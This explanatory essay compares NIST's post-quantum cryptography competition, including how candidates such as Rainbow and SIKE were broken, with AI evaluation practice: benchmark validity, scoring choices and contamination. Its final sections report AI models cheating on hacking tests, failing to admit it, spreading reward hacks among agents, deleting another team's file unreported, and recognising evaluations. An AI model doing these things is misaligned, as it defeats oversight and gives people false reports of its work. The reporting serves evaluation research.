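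Mattsson's proposal would be riskier in AI evaluation. A few bits of security make little difference when an attack is far beyond anyone's means, but many AI thresholds concern capabilities that models already have or may soon have. If a regulator moved such a threshold because a useful model had narrowly failed, the change could expose people to the danger that the threshold was meant to prevent.

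### What fills the same places in AI evaluation

An AI evaluation standard also has to specify an attacker, a property, a reference point and a pass mark.

| Part of the criteria | NIST's category 1 for a KEM | Usual counterpart in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Has the public key and up to 2⁶⁴ answers from the key holder | A user who tries to misuse the model, or anyone or anything that could distort the test |
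| Property | The attacker cannot tell the real shared key from random digits | A broad term such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" |
| Reference point | The search for an AES-128 key | Human performance, an earlier model or nothing |
| Pass mark | Comparable or greater cost by every relevant measure | A score that a developer, buyer or regulator chooses |

A standard can define an attacker partly by its resources, such as how many attempts a simulated misuser gets, which tools it may use and how much computing time it has, much as NIST stated a number of queries. Such limits are harder to set for a developer who trains on the test questions or a model that recognises a test, because the testers may not know that either has happened.

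Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied it to 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts review those that remained. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon it was supposed to measure, the task that stood in for it, the scoring method and the claims based on the results. One well-known benchmark, for instance, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to solve word problems from school mathematics, and its score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones.

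Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions were common among tests of alignment, which measure qualities such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-life tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review covers published academic benchmarks, not the private tests that developers run before a release.

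Bean and colleagues use the American mathematics exam AIME to show how a valid-looking test can mislead. The exam does not allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark made from its questions would not predict how well a model reasons when the numbers are large. The review recommends stating what a definition leaves out, testing the components of a broad ability separately, and checking whether a required answer format affects the score.

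Bean and colleagues examined how researchers design benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues looked for faults in benchmark results. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concerned safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the property each one's creators said it measured. Two benchmarks that measure the same property should rank models in a similar order, and their rankings should be closer to each other than to rankings from benchmarks that measure a different property.

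Safety benchmarks often failed the first check because rankings on tests that were supposed to measure the same thing were only weakly related. Capability benchmarks often failed the second, since a reasoning test could agree with a knowledge test as closely as with another reasoning test. In some cases, agreement depended more on the answer format than on the subject. BBQ is a set of questions intended to reveal social bias, but its accuracy score tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for new commercial models. A buyer could therefore mistake better reasoning for less bias.

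Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad. Two tests may use different but reasonable definitions of bias, and Desai and colleagues had to group the benchmarks themselves because many creators described their aims loosely. Either explanation means that "test for bias" is too vague a requirement for a standard. The call resolved a similar ambiguity in encryption by defining one security property for reused keys and a weaker one for keys used once.

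### Single tries, repeated tries and the pass mark

Different ways of scoring even a clearly defined property can give very different impressions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model tried every question six times.

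The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The same models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The stricter score penalises small lapses heavily. If a model answers one question correctly five times out of six, its ordinary accuracy on that question is 83%, but its consistency score is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four tries from the six avoid the mistake. If it answers the other three questions perfectly, its score for the whole family is still 33%.

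Errors are concentrated in certain questions. If a model with 97.3% accuracy made mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 65% of the time. GPT-6.2 Sol, which has that accuracy, scored 86.9% because it misses some questions repeatedly and nearly always gets the others right. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model missed on all six tries.

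The right score for a standard depends on the decision. A tester who wants to know whether a model can write a working cyberattack should count one success in 16 tries, since an attacker may need only one. A company that wants a model to read delivery labels unsupervised needs it to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues did not test dangerous abilities, but their results show how much the choice of score matters. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on the stricter score. Part of the 29.4-point gap came from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures because the questions were harmless, though a refusal might be the right response to a dangerous request. Counting refusals as correct would raise Claude's strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

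The stricter score has no human reference point. Four people each tried the original question in every family once, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and got 90.8% right. That is below the best models' accuracy on single tries, but nobody asked the people to repeat the questions or try the variants. The human figure also depends on question selection, because Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of the four people had solved the original. They also selected questions that at least one of several older models had failed, so the models' scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. By contrast, AES-128 was a public algorithm that cryptographers had studied for years before NIST used it as a reference, and anyone who attacks it faces the same problem.

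A pass mark would add further difficulties. If a buyer accepted only models that scored at least 85% on the stricter measure, three of the top five would pass. However, the 95% confidence intervals of four of the five include 85%, so a different sample of questions could change which models pass. The exception is GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 92.4%, plus or minus 4.3 points.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% at the highest effort level tested but only 74.3% at low effort. A pass mark therefore needs a stated limit on how much computation the model may use, just as NIST's figures for quantum attacks came with a limit on circuit depth.

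The buyer could build in a margin by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 85%. Only GPT-6.2 Astra would then pass. NIST also built in a margin when it recommended the category 3 version of Kyber as the default. More questions would narrow the intervals, but the buyer would still have to check whether success on these puzzles predicts success on delivery labels.

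## Running the public attack rounds, 2017 to 2022

NIST opened the first round on 21 December 2017 by posting 69 candidates on its website for anyone to attack. Lorenz Panny broke one of them, Guess Again, the same day with eight lines of Python that decrypt its messages without the private key. Schwabe (2025) reprints the code in *Some lessons learned from NIST PQC*. Guess Again turned each bit of a message into 2,000 pairs of numbers, and the second number in each pair showed which group the first belonged to. Panny's program averages the first numbers in two of these groups and determines the bit from which average is larger.

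By the end of the month, researchers had also posted attacks on HK17, Lepton and McNie. The attack on HK17 took about 2¹⁶, or 65,000, simple computations against keys its designers had rated at 128 bits. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) collects these and later attacks on all 69 candidates.

### The first round

Bernstein counted 21 breaks by the end of the first round in January 2019. In 14 cases the attackers had run their attack, and in the other seven the evidence was an estimate of its cost. Some examples:

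| Candidate | Result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| WalnutDSA | Forged signatures or an equivalent private key | Under a second |
| Edon-K | Recovery of the secret | Under a minute |
| DAGS | Break of the 128-bit version | 20 minutes |
| HILA5 | Break of its claimed security against chosen ciphertexts | Fewer than 6,000 queries |
| Picnic | Key recovery from 2⁵⁷ signatures | 2⁶⁴ operations (estimate) |
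| DRS | Attack on the signature scheme | Under 2⁸⁰ operations (estimate) |

Whether a result counted as a break depended on NIST's definitions and on what the designers had claimed. The attack on Giophantus recovered neither a key nor a message, but it could usually tell ciphertexts apart, which was enough to win the security game. Attacks that involved submitting chosen ciphertexts worked against both HILA5 and LEDAkem, but they counted as a break only for HILA5, because LEDAkem's designers had never claimed to resist them. The attack on Picnic needed more signatures than a key holder could produce in four years at a billion a second, but it still counted because it stayed within NIST's limit of 2⁶⁴ signatures.

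NIST's own staff also took part, and three of them attacked the signature candidate pqsigRM, recovering an equivalent private key for its 192-bit version in seconds. NIST also announced an attack on another signature candidate, pqNTRUSign, but later admitted that it had no concrete attack. An independent list of results still described pqNTRUSign as vulnerable.

### The first cut, mergers and repairs

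NIST reduced the field to 26 candidates in January 2019. *Status Report on the First Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Alperin-Sheriff and colleagues, 2019) described the features of the candidates that NIST had kept, and said that NIST kept a few partly for their "uniqueness and elegance". Bernstein objected that the report did not cover the rejected candidates or state how much weight NIST gave each feature. In a talk, NIST listed the broken candidates and called three others too inefficient, which left 17 rejections without an individual explanation.

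NIST gave a general reason in its slides, saying that it wanted fewer candidates but still a diverse set. Some of the 17 closely resembled candidates that stayed. For example, Gravity-SPHINCS was very similar to SPHINCS+. Other reasons emerged only years later, when Bernstein obtained internal documents through a freedom-of-information case. One document gave NIST's reason for rejecting BIG QUAKE, an encryption candidate.

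Teams could also combine their designs. NIST announced four mergers, which turned nine of the original submissions into four second-round candidates. Pornin recalled that some teams merged because they had found their algorithms to be very similar. A merger could also preserve the sound parts of a broken design. HILA5's team joined the team behind Round2, another candidate, to produce Round5, which left out the features that had made the attack on HILA5 possible.

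Teams could also repair their submissions without merging. Picnic's designers changed their algorithm to avoid the attack, and NIST advanced the new version. Kyber, which later won, had a gap in its security proof. The proof was meant to show that breaking Kyber was at least as hard as a certain lattice problem, but it assumed that the public key looked completely random. That assumption failed because Kyber rounded off part of the key to save space. NIST noted the gap and kept Kyber in the process, and the designers stopped compressing the public key in the next version.

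A strict rule against changes would have eliminated Picnic and left Kyber without a valid proof. But a change can also introduce a weakness. Attacks that did not work on the 2017 originals broke modified versions of two signature candidates, qTESLA and MQDSS. After each change, some of the earlier scrutiny also no longer applied. By the third round NIST allowed only minor modifications and required the teams to resubmit their full documentation.

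### The second round and the choice of finalists

Attacks in the second round defeated whole families of candidates. Four of the original submissions, LAKE, LOCKER, Ouroboros-R and RQC, used error-correcting codes that measure the size of an error by the rank of a matrix. Magali Bardet and colleagues, including Philippe Gaborit, who had helped design all four, found a better way to solve the underlying equations. Bernstein used their figures to estimate that attacks on the smallest versions would take between 2⁷⁰ and 2⁹³ operations.

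The attack on LEDAcrypt, a merger of LEDAkem and LEDApkc, exploited weak keys. At the highest security level, about one key in 2⁴⁷·⁷ was weak, and recovering a weak key took as much computation as 2⁴⁹·² AES operations. The attack would probably fail against a single target, but an attacker with many targets could try it on each and would expect to need about 2⁴⁷·⁷ × 2⁴⁹·² ≈ 2⁹⁷ operations per key recovered. The designers had claimed 256 bits of security. Attackers also forged a signature for LUOV, a signature candidate, in under 210 minutes.

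In July 2020, *Status Report on the Second Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Moody, Alagic et al., 2020) named seven finalists and eight alternates. The finalists were the candidates that NIST considered suitable for most uses and likely to be ready soon after the third round. Among the alternates, FrodoKEM uses lattices without extra algebraic structure, a conservative choice that makes it slower, and NIST thought standardizing it could wait. Other alternates performed well enough but needed more analysis, or offered protection in case attacks broke all the schemes based on one branch of mathematics.

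Two years later, NIST explained each of its rejections in *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022). An attack had dramatically reduced the security of GeMSS, a signature alternate, and NIST no longer considered the design mature. NIST rejected the other alternates for reasons other than attacks. It dropped FrodoKEM because three other alternates, BIKE, HQC and SIKE, performed better and avoided structured lattices. NIST had considered NTRU Prime less promising than the finalists in 2020, and nothing since had changed its view. Picnic suited the same uses as SPHINCS+ but was less mature.

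### Rainbow

Rainbow was one of three signature finalists. Its public key is a long list of quadratic formulas in many unknowns, over a number system that has 16 elements in the smallest version. A signature is a set of values for the unknowns. Anyone can check it by putting the values into the formulas and comparing the results with the document's hash. A forger would have to solve the equations, and no efficient method is known for random equations of this kind. The signer can solve them because they were built from two layers of easier equations, then disguised by mixing the unknowns with one another and the formulas with one another. The private key contains the information needed to undo the mixing.

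Even with the disguise, there is a hidden set of inputs for which every public formula gives zero, and finding one exposes much of the private key. The cryptographer Ward Beullens discovered a faster way to find one. An attacker picks a vector at random and uses it with the public key to write down a set of linear equations. Because of the way the layers fit together, there is roughly a one in 16 chance that one of the hidden inputs satisfies all of them. The equations are easy to solve, and doing so eliminates most of the unknowns. The attacker then tries to find the hidden input by solving the much smaller quadratic system that remains. If there is no solution, the attacker picks another vector and starts again.

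Beullens ran the attack on the smallest version of Rainbow from the second round and recovered the private key in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. An earlier attack, near the beginning of the third round, had already reduced Rainbow's security by between 20 and 55 bits, with the largest losses in the versions meant to be strongest. Alagic and colleagues wrote in 2022 that NIST lacked confidence in Rainbow's security and had not selected it.

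### SIKE

The attack on Rainbow came in time for NIST to take it into account, but the attack on SIKE came too late. In July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round, calling it attractive because of its small keys and ciphertexts. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a private key for the smallest third-round version in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

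SIKE came from SIDH, a 2011 key exchange in which two people start from the same public elliptic curve. Each takes a secret walk from curve to curve, using an isogeny (a map between elliptic curves) for every step, and publishes the final curve. An eavesdropper who sees only the first and last curves still has no known efficient way to find the route between them.

To arrive at a shared secret, though, Alice must repeat her walk starting from Bob's final curve, and Bob must repeat his from hers. Directions from one curve make no sense on another unless something connects the two curves. So Bob also publishes where his secret map sends two agreed points on the starting curve, and Alice does the same. Alice uses Bob's points to translate her directions to his curve. The points they both published were the extra information that made SIKE vulnerable.

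The mathematics that exploits them dates from 1997. Two elliptic curves can be combined into a two-dimensional object called an abelian surface. A map from such a surface usually leads to another surface that does not separate into two curves. Ernst Kani worked out exactly when the resulting surface does separate, for reasons unrelated to encryption.

Castryck and Decru used Kani's theorem to test guesses about Bob's walk. The attacker guesses the first few steps and combines the guess with Bob's published points to construct a map from a pair of curves. The resulting surface separates into two curves if the guess is right, and almost never does if it is wrong. The attacker can therefore confirm the route a few steps at a time. In the version they attacked, Bob's walk has 137 steps with about three choices at each, or roughly 2²¹⁷ possible routes, but checking the route in stages takes at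 most several hundred tests.

Larger keys were no remedy. A follow-up recovered a key for the largest version in 11 seconds.

Schwabe describes this as a full break without any "warning". Craig Costello had described SIDH as "a decade unscathed" in a 2021 paper. SIKE's designers had reduced its key sizes after a 2019 analysis suggested that the known attacks required more computing resources than people had thought. Capable researchers had tried to break it. Panny and Chloe Martindale wrote a 2019 paper on approaches that did not work, and in 2022 Martindale and Luciano Maino independently found an attack similar to Castryck and Decru's.

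SIKE's collapse came with some warning. Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that the extra points weakened some modified versions of SIDH, so specialists knew where to look. But SIKE, unlike Rainbow, had not visibly weakened beforehand, and its record of known attacks in June 2022 showed nothing seriously wrong.

### How many candidates failed

Bernstein wanted to know how well different ways of selecting algorithms avoid such failures. He counted a candidate as broken if an attack on its smallest version was known to need fewer computing resources than finding an AES-128 key, the minimum security level in NIST's call. He considered only the original 2017 designs, ignored mistakes in their software and stopped counting on 1 November 2023. When the resources needed for an attack were unclear, he treated the candidate as unbroken.

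The mergers and repairs complicated the comparison. Bernstein split most of the merged candidates back into their original parts, but treated Round5 and the repaired Picnic as new designs and left them out. By this method, NIST's 26 second-round candidates correspond to 28 of the original 69.

| Group | Candidates | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round candidates | 69 | 33 | 48% |
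| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken and advanced by NIST | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken and dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Surprisingly, as the last two rows show, NIST kept 10 of the 12 candidates that later failed and only 18 of the other 36. Bernstein calculated that someone choosing 28 candidates at random would have had less than a one in 100 chance of doing so badly.

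That calculation assumes that candidates fail independently, and Bernstein acknowledges that they do not. The four rank-based candidates shared one weakness, and LEDAkem and LEDApkc shared another, so the ten failures came from only six weaknesses. With numbers this small, the result is weak evidence that NIST chose worse than chance.

Bernstein offers two explanations. NIST may have favoured fast algorithms, which may be weaker. Or NIST's choices may have attracted more attacks, in which case some of the 20 rejected candidates have weaknesses nobody has looked for. If attackers broke six more of those 20 and no other candidates, the failure rate for all 48 would rise to 37.5%, slightly above the rate for NIST's choices. Bernstein tested neither explanation. He also had a stake in the matter, since NIST had rejected his NTRU Prime, although it selected SPHINCS+, which he had also helped design.

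The overall failure rate depends much less on such assumptions. A quarter of the designs that had survived a year of public attacks failed within the next five years.

### The chance that a survivor is still breakable

Bernstein had also proposed a simple model of this risk. Let *p*(*M*) be the probability that someone publicly breaks a new algorithm within *M* months, and *p*(∞) the probability that someone ever does. Suppose that a competition waits 36 months and picks a winner at random from the algorithms that remain unbroken. The chance that the winner is breakable is then

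(*p*(∞) − *p*(36)) ÷ (1 − *p*(36)).

The numerator is the share of algorithms that fail only after 36 months, and the denominator is the share that survive that long. Bernstein illustrated it with 1,000 imaginary algorithms. Attackers break 100 of them in the first 36 months and another ten by month 180, so *p*(36) is 0.1 and *p*(180) is 0.11. Nobody can observe *p*(∞), but it must be at least *p*(180). The chance that the winner is breakable is therefore at least 0.01 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1%, because at least ten of the 900 algorithms eligible to win are breakable. MD5, a hash function from 1992, is an example of such a late failure. Researchers did not publicly disprove its claimed security until 12 years later.

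NIST's actual candidates did far worse than the hypothetical ones. Attackers broke 21 of the 69 in the first round and 12 of the remaining 48 (25%) afterwards. The early losses were in line with Bernstein's estimate, based on the AES competition, that about a third of new algorithms fail within 12 months.

Waiting longer lowered the failure rate. By early July 2022, attackers had broken 32 of the 69 candidates on Bernstein's list, and only one of the remaining 37, SIKE, fell by November 2023, a rate of 2.7%. Any process that skips broken algorithms has no failures on the day it chooses, and the 2.7% covers only 16 months of further attacks, compared with nearly five years for the 25%. It will prove too low if more candidates fail. Bernstein left the later rounds out of his study partly for this reason.

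Because competitions don't pick winners at random, a second version of the model makes half of all algorithms fast and half slow, and the fastest survivor wins. If ten fast algorithms enter and each has a 50% chance of failing early, all ten will fail in only one of every 1,024 competitions on average, so a fast algorithm nearly always wins. The risk then depends on how often fast algorithms fail late. If they do so more often than slow ones, choosing the fastest survivor is more dangerous than choosing a survivor at random. Bernstein did not show that fast algorithms fail late more often, and speed also benefits security, because users can choose larger keys without making their systems too slow.

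### Scarce experts

The model treats the discovery of attacks as a matter of time, but discovery also depends on who is looking. NIST has argued that competitions "can focus the attention of cryptographers around the world". Bernstein doubts that they always do. Few people have both the skill and the willingness to attack algorithms in public, and a competition divides their time among all its candidates. It also gives them more designs to attack, since many teams would never have written theirs without it. The average candidate might therefore receive no more attention than an algorithm published outside a competition.

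This problem is worst in the first round and eases as the list gets shorter, but even a short list may not get enough time. The AES competition allowed nine months for comments on its five finalists. European researchers who studied the finalists thought the effort spent on them was very limited compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s. NIST gave its post-quantum finalists about twice as long.

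Some signs suggest that selection attracts attackers. Rainbow and SIKE were both on NIST's short list when they were broken. When researchers found an attack on the type of signature used by GeMSS, DualModeMS and Gui, they worked out numerical examples only for GeMSS, the one NIST had kept. But many attacks apply to whole families of schemes, whether or not NIST has selected a member. The dispute remains open because nobody has measured how many hours cryptanalysts spent on each candidate.

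The rules also influenced what kind of attack people looked for. None of the 33 breaks used a quantum algorithm, although the process was meant to prepare for quantum computers. For nearly every candidate, the best known attack was closer to beating the 2¹²⁸ steps of an ordinary search for an AES-128 key than the 2⁶⁴ steps of a quantum search, so researchers had more reason to improve ordinary attacks. Bernstein suspects that this slowed research on quantum attacks. The lack of quantum breaks may also mean that the candidates resist quantum attacks well, or that such attacks are too hard to find.

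Discussion was also concentrated. Schwabe analysed 2,805 messages he had collected from NIST's public mailing list up to September 2022. Fifteen people sent more than half of them, while 131 of the 369 addresses sent just one. A single address accounted for more than 30% of all the words from people outside NIST. These figures measure how much people posted, but a researcher who posted only once may have found the most important attack. Still, they suggest that a newcomer with a doubt about a candidate would have had to join a conversation dominated by a few regulars.

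### Errors in the winning designs

Schwabe, who helped design Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+, warns at the start of his talk that it is biased, but much of it is about his own teams' mistakes. Six days after the first round opened, Peter Pessl reported a bug in Dilithium's software that made pairs of supposedly independent random numbers equal. An attacker could have used this to recover the private key. The designers fixed the bug the next day.

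Other errors lasted longer. Dilithium hashed each message to 384 bits, which gives only 192 bits of protection against someone finding two messages with the same hash, too few for the highest security category. The original security proof for SPHINCS+ depended on finding a second input with the same hash as the first, but for the short inputs involved, such an input usually doesn't exist. In April 2022, less than three months before NIST selected SPHINCS+, Sydney Antonov found an attack on versions that use the hash function SHA-256. The attack required more computation than the minimum for category 1 but less than the minimums for categories 3 and 5, the levels claimed for those versions.

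The teams could correct these errors without abandoning the underlying ideas, whereas the attack on SIKE left nothing to repair. But people's confidence in the candidates rested partly on proofs and reference programs, and both turned out to be less reliable than they looked. Schwabe and others also collected the candidates' programs, tested them in a common framework, and found faulty code in almost every scheme, including memory-handling errors. In one exchange that Schwabe quotes, a reader asked why a program still worked when some of its numbers could grow too large. The reply was that the test scripts probably never triggered the problem.

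Based on this experience, Schwabe wants teams to use modern software engineering, have computers check their proofs early, and try algorithms in real systems as soon as possible. He would also move the discussion off Google Groups, and he asks participants to "be nice to each other". Elsewhere in the talk, he criticises the speed comparisons because the people who ran the two main testing projects, one of which he helped to run, had also submitted candidates. He would have preferred the competition's organisers to make the comparisons.

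### What made a break decisive

Attackers demonstrated 20 of the 33 breaks on Bernstein's list by running them, which made those breaks hard to dispute. Someone who doubted Panny's attack on Guess Again could encrypt a message, run his eight lines of code and see whether the message came back. They could repeat the test with a new key or message, so the designers couldn't argue that he had been lucky with one example. It also didn't matter who Panny was or whether he had a rival candidate.

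The other 13 breaks were estimates, and the minimum security level in NIST's call was essential for judging them. In 12 of these cases, the attack needed an estimated 2⁹⁷ operations or so at most, while a search for an AES-128 key takes two billion times as many trial encryptions. The gap was so large that people could disagree about exactly how to weigh operations and memory use and still agree that the candidate had failed.

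The exception was EMBLEM, a lattice candidate. Bernstein estimated that it fell short by only 7 bits, by scaling down NIST's disputed estimate for Kyber-512. He admitted that a more precise calculation might reverse the result. Beullens had reported an attack on HiMQ-3, a signature candidate, that took 2¹⁰⁹·⁹ operations of a different kind. Bernstein could not tell whether this was less computation than breaking AES-128, and left HiMQ-3 among the unbroken candidates.

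Nobody had to make such a judgement about SIKE, because Castryck and Decru had released their program, and anyone with the right software could run it and recover a key. SIKE's designers acknowledged that the algorithm was insecure and told people not to use it.

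## How AI evaluations fail under pressure

AI researchers also hold public competitions, and entrants have broken the scoring rules of at least one. In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, Yarin Gal (2024) describes a challenge he helped organise at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. Each entrant submitted a program that marked brain tumours on MRI scans and highlighted where its markings were uncertain, so that a surgeon would not plan an operation around a false tumour.

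The organisers struggled to turn this aim into a score. If they only penalised programs for marking healthy tissue, a program that never reported a tumour would get a perfect score. If they also rewarded programs for finding tumours, they still had to decide how much to penalise a tiny error on the far side of the brain that would not affect the surgery. They fixed the loopholes they could find before opening the challenge, but entrants found more. Some exploited a numerical flaw in one of the calculations to raise their scores without making their programs safer. The organisers revised the metric for the following year and tried to anticipate further exploits.

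As in NIST's rounds, outsiders with something to gain found flaws that careful designers had missed. But a cryptanalyst who broke a candidate wanted everyone to know, while an entrant who found a flaw in Gal's metric had more to gain by keeping quiet. NIST could also discard a broken candidate and continue with the others, but Gal and his colleagues needed a metric every year, and each repair made new scores harder to compare with old ones.

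Gal concluded that testers should always assume somebody is trying to defeat the evaluation, but some of the most damaging failures since then did not depend on anyone trying to.

### Contaminated questions and faulty scoring

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of whether AI models could fix bugs in real software. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. Three experts checked each problem independently. The problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it cannot see.

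OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were responsible for the slow progress. It chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 82 problems, or 59.4%. In 49, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. One test required a function whose name the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the remaining seven had other faults.

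Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved only the other problems would score 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time. OpenAI described the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, so a model might still score higher, but the faults may help explain why progress had slowed.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it drew the parameter from training data about a later version of the software. This is an example of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers.

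To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5, question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task. All three could reproduce the original repair or the task's exact wording for some tasks. OpenAI also found evidence that models did better on tasks they had seen in training, but did not say how much better.

Overly strict tests lower a model's score and contamination raises it, so a score of 80% can look plausible while containing large errors in both directions. OpenAI chose to audit problems that o3 often failed, so the audit was likely to find tests that reject correct repairs and unlikely to find tests that accept wrong ones.

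OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The research group Epoch AI now labels the old benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Yet in the same month as OpenAI's announcement, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) praised the original SWE-bench because its tasks are real bugs that programmers had to fix. Both judgements can be right, because a task can have good construct validity even if the models have already seen the answers.

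### Cheating on the task

A model can also complete a task by breaking its rules. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines cheating as using an out-of-scope or forbidden action as a shortcut to a goal. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models cheated in hacking tests, which require them to find a string hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI tested five models and ran 475 trials on each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five sometimes tried to cheat, and how often they tried did not consistently rise or fall with capability.

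AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating. This monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats the measured cheating rates as minimums. Asking the models afterwards could not replace the monitor, because they did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. In one case, a setup error had made a task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it triggered a security alert.

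Cheating can greatly inflate a score. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), the security researcher Michael Kouremetis gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Increasingly strong warnings reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even under the strongest warning, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and the warnings made four models cheat more.

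AISI checks the records by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, successful cheating has not affected any result it has published. Checking by hand takes time and does not always make a result usable. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another testing organisation.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan gave the models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which a model had to free up space on a shared system. The model deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

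| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

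These figures can still change with the benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported results from a different cheating benchmark that was still in development. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two were tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two benchmarks probably tempt models in different ways.

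A model's surroundings also affect how often it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents shared a record of their work, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat still cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. A test of agents working alone could therefore badly underestimate how often the same model cheats in a team.

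### Models that recognise a test

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen cars reduced their emissions during laboratory tests. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Gal uses the case to show how a manufacturer can satisfy a metric and defeat its purpose. Volkswagen's engineers had to build the test mode deliberately, but an AI model may behave differently in a test without anyone planning it.

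Nothing like this can happen with a cipher. ML-KEM performs the same computation whether its input comes from a customer or a cryptanalyst.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers pre-release tests of models. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure does not measure how often the model decided that it was being tested, or whether it then acted differently.

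Anthropic's own investigation came closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and had a second model score each test record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice. The score was 6 or more in 43% of Mythos 5.2's records and 36% of Opus 5.5's. But cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how the choices changed, or even whether they became better or worse.

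Testers can't measure how often a model recognizes a test by counting how often it says so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The model's predecessor identified fewer evaluations (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (in 11% of interactions).

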